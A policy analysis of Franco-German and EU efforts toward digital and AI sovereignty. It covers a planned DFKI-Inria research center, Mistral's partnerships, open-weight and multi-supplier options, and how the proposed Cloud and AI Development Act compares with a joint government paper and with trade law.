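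Some requests directly concerned sovereignty. Participants called GPU capacity crucial and wanted a choice between interchangeable products at every level. They suggested that an independent EU authority award a label to products that preserve sovereignty. Cloud and telecoms suppliers such as OVHcloud, Scaleway and Deutsche Telekom took part in the infrastructure workshops, so some of the people who asked for the label would want it for their own products. But participants warned that setting the standard too high could slow everything down, and they named the cost of sovereignty as one of the biggest challenges.

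Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, helped present these findings to the two governments in April, according to Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue* (2026). Two months later he signed the agreement with DFKI. The proposals are meant to feed into an EU scheme that lets governments subsidize large cross-border industrial projects. The scheme could also help fund the center.

### The case for the center

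The center's plans match these requests fairly well. Suppose a factory wants a program that reads maintenance notes and suggests why a pump has failed. Researchers could take an open-weight model, train it further on the factory's notes and shrink it to run on a computer beside the production line. This needs far less computing than training a model from scratch. Because the program runs on site, the notes never leave the building and no foreign government could switch it off.

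DFKI and Inria have relevant experience from FAIRe, their project on AI for small devices. The Project Factory is supposed to close the gap that participants described between research and products. If it succeeds, a pump manufacturer that would otherwise have paid for an American service may not need one.

Inria has shown that a research institute can produce software used worldwide. Its machine-learning library scikit-learn, first released in 2010, did not need a gigafactory. But Inria created Probabl, the spin-off that builds on the library, more than a decade later, and the center will have to move much faster to affect the current debate.

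The center may help most by training researchers. Mistral's founders studied in France and worked at Google DeepMind and Meta before starting the company, so American laboratories helped train the people behind Europe's best model. A joint center could give researchers another reason to stay in Europe, and some could later take their skills to Mistral or EFAI. Others will leave for American companies that pay better, and a summer school can't prevent that.

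The institutes also hope to make trustworthiness a European strength. This is most plausible where buyers have to prove how a system behaves, as in hospitals or power grids. A laboratory good at testing could make a European product easier to approve, though American companies can pay for testing too. For ordinary office work, customers will probably keep choosing the model that gives the best answers.

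### The case against

The center has no announced budget, computers or staff for training a large general model. Research also takes years; the NEARBY and FAIRe projects were each given about three. If Washington repeated its order in 2028, a German software company would need another model immediately, and the center could not build one in time.

Specialized models may also lose their advantage. A three-year project that starts now will finish around the end of 2029 and have to compete with the general models of that time. One of those might read the maintenance notes better than the specialized model, without any extra training. This is the main technical uncertainty in the case for the center. The safest projects are those where a general model would be unsuitable no matter how capable it was, because the data are secret, the device has no connection, or the answer must arrive within milliseconds.

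Most specialized models are built on another developer's general model, so the center would depend on Mistral, or on the Chinese developer of a model such as GLM-5.3, for the next version of the general model.

### European company models

Mistral can already offer customers a finished general model, which the center cannot. Its partnership with SAP and the French and German governments also gives it a way to reach public offices. In November 2025, the partners announced a plan to put Mistral's models into SAP's administrative software, for tasks such as sorting invoices and helping officials check whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

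A good model can handle these tasks without being the best, and officials can check its answers, such as whether it put an invoice in the right category. The partnership could therefore replace American models in a large amount of routine work even if Mistral's models never match them. It would also make the two administrations more dependent on SAP, whose software is notoriously hard to leave. Judging the partnership's success would require knowing how many officials use the tools every week, how many mistakes the tools make, and whether a ministry could replace Mistral's model without replacing SAP.

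### A copy on one's own machines

An open-weight model protects best against a sudden cut-off. Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Anyone can download it, but few have the hardware to run it comfortably. Its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 1,050 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. That would nearly fill six GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, leaving little room for the text the model is working on. Large 4 uses only 49 billion parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing, but all of them have to be in memory. LeMagIT considers the cost of running the model its biggest weakness.

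The town hall would do better with a much smaller model or a shared copy. Twenty towns could pay a regional IT provider to run a shared copy, which would cost each town less than having its own machine sit idle at night.

Chinese open-weight models score higher in several tests and are a sensible emergency backup for some companies. A ministry would have more trouble using them, because China is very unlikely to qualify as a trusted partner state and nobody can fully inspect a trillion parameters for unwanted behavior. The joint paper's headquarters criterion applies to providers, and the governments do not explain whether it covers a model that a German provider downloaded from a Chinese company.

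### Several suppliers

A customer can also keep using the best American model while preparing to lose access to it. The software company would connect its program to two models, test both regularly, and normally use the stronger one.

A second supplier has to be in another country, or at least offer a copy of its model that the customer can keep. A customer with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, would have had much less protection in June than it expected. A weaker backup model is acceptable if the company knows in advance which tasks the model can handle. Adding such a supplier is probably the cheapest option for most businesses, and they could do it within weeks.

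### The December alliance

Eight large companies joined the effort on 2 December at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, where the governments also launched EFAI. They are Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists their main plans:

- Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for chip production, will develop computing capacity in Europe.
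- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create centers for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on low-emission aircraft.

The alliance has two advantages over the center. Its members have money, and several of them will use the results themselves. BMW, for example, can test a new model in its own cars and doesn't need a Project Factory to find a willing carmaker. The plan for vehicle models is also very close to what manufacturers had requested in the workshops, so the largest companies may have already made their own arrangements. The center could be more useful to smaller firms, which can't arrange a partnership with Mistral themselves.

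So far the alliance is a set of pledges. The French presidency, which hosted the event, estimates that the projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. That is a substantial sum for industrial research, but about the same as Mistral's last funding round.

### Where the center could make a difference

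The center could prevent some dependence on American models, because a hospital that adopts a good European program from the start has no American one to replace. The dates in this table are rough estimates that assume projects start in 2027 and take about as long as NEARBY and FAIRe did.

| Dependence on American suppliers | What the center could contribute | When | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
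| Models for factories, hospitals and small devices | Specialized models that customers run themselves | 2029–2031 | Customers still pay for them two years after the grant ends |
| Lock-in to one general model | Public tests of substitutes and tools for switching | 2028–2029 | A company works for a week without its American model |
| Expertise | Exchanges and training | After 2030 | Former staff build or run AI at European companies and public offices |
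| Chips | Software that runs on several makers' processors | After 2030 | A customer changes chips without rewriting its programs |
| Frontier models | People and ideas for Mistral or EFAI | Unclear | A European model near the top of independent tests |

The option in the second row is the most promising in the short run. Few companies have time to check which of a dozen open models can take over their work, and the companies that sell models are poor judges of this. DFKI and Inria could test the models on German and French documents at modest cost and repeat the tests whenever a new model came out.

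Papers, prototypes and partners will be much easier to count than any of the results in the table. A fairer test would start with the center's industrial partners recording, in 2027 and again in 2030, which tasks they give to American models and how long they could manage without them.

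## From a non-binding paper to EU law and public purchasing

The joint paper is not binding, so its criteria will only have force if they become part of a law or a contract. France and Germany mostly had EU law in mind, and name the Cloud and AI Development Act.

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 3 June, two weeks before the joint paper came out. French and German officials may have influenced the draft earlier, but the two governments must now negotiate any changes they want with 25 other governments and the European Parliament.

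### What the Commission proposed

The Tech Sovereignty Package includes the Act, a revision of the EU's law on chips and a strategy for open-source software. A strategy creates no legal duties, so the Act is the part that matters most to public buyers. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that many see it as the EU's first attempt to turn voluntary sovereignty certification into binding law.

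The European Commission starts from the fact that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. It wants Europe to at least triple its data center capacity by 2030. By 2035, it wants the most critical public services to run on sovereign clouds. The rules for public buyers would work in four steps:

1. **Assessment:** A cloud provider applies for one of four assurance levels. For level 1 it assesses itself. For levels 2 to 4 it pays an independent auditor, who reviews the result every year.
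2. **Recognition:** A national authority checks the evidence, and authorities in other member states get 60 days to object. The Commission settles disputes and keeps a public register of recognized services.
3. **Risk:** Each member state works out which public activities help preserve public order, and assigns them level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission can overrule a choice it finds inadequate.
4. **Purchase:** Public bodies use services at level 1 for ordinary work and at the assigned level for the rest.

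The town hall's program for summarizing letters would probably need only level 1, which many American providers could declare for themselves. But if a hospital's government assigned patient records to level 3 and the hospital's current cloud reached only level 2, the hospital would have at most 12 months to move.

Buyers could avoid these duties if no suitable recognized service exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if the cost would be "disproportionate". The Commission proposes no figure for what counts as disproportionate, so a reluctant buyer would have plenty of room to argue that the exception applies.

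The assurance levels apply to cloud services, so they would probably cover a closed model that a ministry uses over the internet, but not a model that runs on the ministry's own computers. Under a softer rule for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European technology industry, but this credit must be "ancillary and not decisive".

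The Act's purchasing rules would also not apply to public undertakings in the utilities sector, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Eubelius. A city-owned power company could therefore have more freedom in its purchasing than the city's library.

### How the proposal compares with the joint paper

| Subject | Joint paper | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
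| Force | Political guidance | Binding law, with fines for providers that break it |
| Technology | Everything from chips to satellites | Mostly cloud services, with some rules on AI systems and data centers |
| Foreign providers | Allowed from trusted partner states, which nobody has named | Allowed at level 3 from countries on a published list |
| Weaknesses | Strengths elsewhere can make up for them | One failed requirement blocks the level and all higher ones |
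| European jobs and suppliers | One of six dimensions | Credit that cannot decide a contract |
| Open source | "can and should play an important role" | Governments must encourage its use |
| Private companies | No conditions on their purchases | Voluntary assessments, which the Commission could make compulsory in critical sectors |
| Defense and national security | Excluded | Included in the risk assessments |

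Both texts tie requirements to risk and allow foreign partners. Neither would stop the town hall from using an American cloud for its newsletter.

France and Germany ask for more on the subjects that are hardest to put into a purchasing law, such as skilled staff, leading research and access to space, and they give more weight to European jobs. The heading of the Commission's article on open source includes the words "open source first", but the text only requires governments to encourage it. Fermigier, who wanted the joint paper to make this principle enforceable, would find little more to enforce here. He might prefer the Commission's treatment of contract lots, since member states would at least have to support dividing contracts "where appropriate". They would also aim to award 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

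The joint paper is looser than the Commission's proposed scheme on the points that decide whether a provider gets a contract. An American service with a good exit plan and many European employees might do well under the paper. At level 3 of the Commission's scheme, the same service would fail unless the United States was on the list of approved countries. Level 4 has no exception for approved countries.

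To get on the list, a country must have no measures that force a cloud provider to carry out sanctions or embargoes, unless those measures are also legitimate under EU or national law. This condition is especially hard to meet, though Japan and the United Kingdom might do so because their sanctions overlap heavily with the EU's. The US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court would be a problem, as would the power Washington used against Anthropic in June.

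The Commission would also have to remove a country that no longer met the conditions. The joint paper does not specify who decides when a partner stops being trustworthy. Here the Commission would decide, and it would have the uncomfortable task of announcing the decision.

### The negotiations up to December 2026

The European Commission's proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, so the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must agree on the same text. Neither appears to have adopted a position by early December.

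Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), they want the Act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its own companies compete. These two aims roughly match the defensive and proactive halves of the joint paper. A report becomes Parliament's position only after a vote, and members can amend it heavily before then.

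The closest the governments have come to a common view is a set of conclusions that the Council of the European Union adopted in December 2025, before the proposal. The conclusions treat digital sovereignty as open, risk-based and globally cooperative, according to Europe.Table's *Telecoms Council* (2025). Germany pushed for more ambition. The Council wrote that the EU must be better able to "understand, access, develop, manage, protect and responsibly adopt" technology. Six months later, France and Germany kept "develop" in their own definition and added the more contentious "control".

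No other government is publicly known to have adopted the joint definition. The best evidence of other governments' views is still the ministers' meeting of 9 June, where Sweden and Spain were cautious and Poland asked for common standards. Poland's request is closer to the Commission's fixed levels than to a scheme in which each buyer chooses its own weights.

The voting rules give France and Germany a strong position but no veto. A law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of that population. They would need at least two more governments to block a law, but a law they both opposed would need the support of almost every other government to pass. Sweden alone can't block a law they support, and they will have to offer countries like Spain something to win their votes.

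Even if the Act were agreed quickly and entered into force in mid-2027, its rules would apply only from mid-2028. Member states would have to finish their first risk assessments by then, and a hospital that had to change its cloud service could have until mid-2029 to do so.

### Limits from trade and purchasing law

Two sets of rules already limit how far a public buyer can prefer European suppliers. EU law forbids discrimination between companies from different member states, so a French ministry can't reserve an ordinary contract for French cloud providers. Award criteria must also relate to the contract, so a buyer may ask who will run the service and from where, but it can't easily give a bidder points for employing many people in Europe on unrelated work. This makes some indicators in dimension 3.3 legally risky.

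The second set comes from the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Government Procurement. The agreement's members include the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not China. For the contracts it covers, buyers must treat suppliers from other member countries no worse than domestic ones. They also may not treat a locally established company worse because it is foreign-owned, which is roughly what the joint paper's headquarters criterion does.

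The same agreement forbids buyers from considering conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. Dimension 3.3 and the Commission's credit for helping the European technology industry both come close to being such conditions. Making the credit small might not solve the problem, because the ban has no exception for small amounts.

There are exceptions for national security and for measures necessary to protect public order, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. This probably explains why the Commission uses the phrase "public order" so often. A rule that keeps court files or emergency calls away from foreign governments is much easier to defend under the exception than one that helps European companies sell office software.

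Warso and Irion criticize the public-order test as too narrow and expect the Act to preserve the status quo. They would rather use public purchasing to build up an open-source European alternative. Their forecast is convincing, since much everyday office work would stay at level 1. But a broader test would be harder to defend in a trade dispute, and no wording avoids both problems.

Because the joint paper defers to the EU's trade commitments, a buyer could apply the headquarters criterion to a Chinese provider much more easily than to an American one. American companies have most of the market, so the criterion would be hardest to apply to the providers Europe depends on most.

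### American objections and the bill

The US government can add to the pressure from American companies. A European Parliament research service briefing on the European Commission's proposal, last updated on 18 November, notes that Washington has increasingly pushed the EU to weaken its digital rules, and refers to a February 2025 White House directive against the "unfair exploitation of American innovation". European governments therefore have to consider US tariffs on cars and machinery when they vote on a cloud computing law, which is especially unpleasant for Germany.

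Cost is the more ordinary obstacle. The Commission expects savings on IT systems and faster purchasing to offset what public authorities spend on compliance. That may be true over ten years, but a hospital pays for a migration before it sees the savings. *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty 'package'* (Le Maistre, 2026), published the day after the launch, reports "no sign of any capital commitments". The joint paper doesn't contain any either.

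Audits could also favor the wrong companies. Amazon can easily afford an annual audit, while a cloud provider with forty employees may have to choose between an audit and a new engineer. The Commission gives small companies automatic recognition at level 1, but American providers can compete there too. For the more protected contracts, small companies would need the same audits as everyone else.

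Connect Europe (2026), the association of European telecommunications companies, wants the law to do more to create demand for European providers without adding paperwork. It asks for real market opportunities for these providers, "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements and sustained investment support. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* calls for criteria that an auditor can verify and for openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework".

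### What the two governments did next

The Franco-German Ministerial Council announced in Augustusburg on 17 July that France and Germany were "joining forces" for the EU negotiations on the package. This may be the most useful decision of the summer, because the two countries often enter such negotiations with different demands.

They also agreed to:

- work together on conditions for data centers, including energy supply, waste heat and faster permits
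- speed up the use of AI in industry, especially in smaller companies
- choose flagship projects for industrial AI, including some in the car industry

The conclusions on digital sovereignty neither mention the headquarters criterion nor list trusted partners. The governments want to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers" and also continue partnering with "leading nations in digitalization and AI", which in AI most obviously means the United States.

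In the same document, the two governments also call for the EU to strictly limit unnecessary new bureaucracy. The Act would bring audits, a register and a risk assessment every two years. The governments could argue that this bureaucracy is necessary, but opponents of the Act can easily quote the passage against it.

The Franco-German Forum for the Future is meant to do more practical work. It has a firmer legal basis than the joint paper because Article 22 of the Treaty of Aachen provides for it. The two governments decided in August 2025 to direct it toward digital policy.

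Its first task is the catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public buyers. The catalogue could save the town hall weeks of searching, but the town hall would normally still have to hold a tender and let unlisted companies bid. The Commission also plans the register of recognized cloud services and a catalogue of open-source software that public bodies share. A Franco-German catalogue would be most useful if it appeared well before the Act applied and covered products that the Commission's lists leave out, such as AI models.

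The second task is to develop a method for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses. BMDS planned a first event on this at VivaTech on 18 June, with both digital ministers and the European Network for Technological Resilience & Sovereignty. In its German press release, BMDS describes the task more broadly, as a framework for assessing Europe's critical dependencies. That is a different task, because a company can estimate what a price increase would cost it without knowing whether its supplier is critical to Europe.

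Suppose a software company pays €100,000 a year for an American AI model, and the supplier raises the price by 20%. Another model is available at the old price, but switching would cost €60,000, which would take three years to recover. The company stays, so lock-in costs it €20,000 a year. If it also has a 2% chance each year of losing access to the model, and that would cost €200,000 in lost work, the expected loss is €4,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of the price increase.

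A method that stopped there would make foreign cut-offs look like a minor problem, because it wouldn't account for a cut-off hitting thousands of companies on the same day, when they all need the same replacements and programmers. The 2% is also a guess, and doubling it doubles the result. The Forum's method will need to show a range of outcomes to help anyone decide how much to spend on a second supplier.

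As of early December, neither task appears to have produced a public result.

### Binding or voluntary criteria

The best argument for binding criteria is that without them, each buyer has a reason to wait for the others to switch first. A town hall that switches to a small European provider pays for the move and takes the risk, while everyone benefits from a larger European industry. If all public bodies have to switch their sensitive work at about the same time, the provider gets enough customers to improve its service. Voluntary schemes also spread slowly, as the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework did in its first months.

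A single EU law would also spare providers from proving the same thing separately in each of the 27 member states. Gaia-X sees the joint paper as a chance to turn broad political aims into practical requirements in this way.

The Commission admits that enforcing the EU's data protection law led public bodies to write stronger contracts but produced "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". Customers mostly stayed with the same cloud providers. A sovereignty law could have the same result if most buyers only have to check that their provider has declared itself to be at level 1. Officials who might have asked harder questions could then treat the legal minimum as enough.

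People can use voluntary criteria now and correct them more easily, which matters for AI because a sensible rule about models can be out of date within a year. The Commission plans to review the requirements for each level at least every 18 months, which partly addresses this problem. Voluntary criteria would also spare small public offices another compliance process.

On balance, binding rules make the most sense for services whose failure would hurt people who had no say in the purchase, such as patients and people waiting for a court decision. These services should have to meet a minimum standard whatever their other strengths, rather than the joint paper's flexible scoring. Voluntary advice is enough for something like a town hall's newsletter. The case for requiring buyers to favor European jobs is much weaker, because that would invite trade disputes and do little to keep a hospital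 running if its digital services were cut off.

### What has legal effect so far

A public buyer can already make some of the joint paper's criteria binding by writing them into a contract. Open interfaces, a tested exit plan and a list of software components are the safest choices, because they concern the service and apply equally to bidders from every country. If a losing bidder challenged a more doubtful criterion in court, the buyer could not rely on the joint paper as legal authority.

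National law can go further. In May 2024, two years before the joint paper, France adopted a law on online security and regulation. It requires state bodies that store particularly sensitive data in private clouds to protect it from non-EU authorities whose access EU law does not allow.

| Step | Legal effect in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint paper of June 2026 | None |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | None until Parliament and the Council adopt it |
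| Ministerial council's conclusions of July 2026 | None, though the governments made political commitments |
| Forum for the Future | Has a basis in a treaty, but cannot bind buyers |
| French law of May 2024 | Binds French state bodies |
| Commission's cloud contracts of April 2026 | Bind the Commission and the four winning bidders |

The only two steps that bind a buyer predate the joint paper. A single ministry could take the third by copying the exit plan into its next tender, without waiting for the EU to act.
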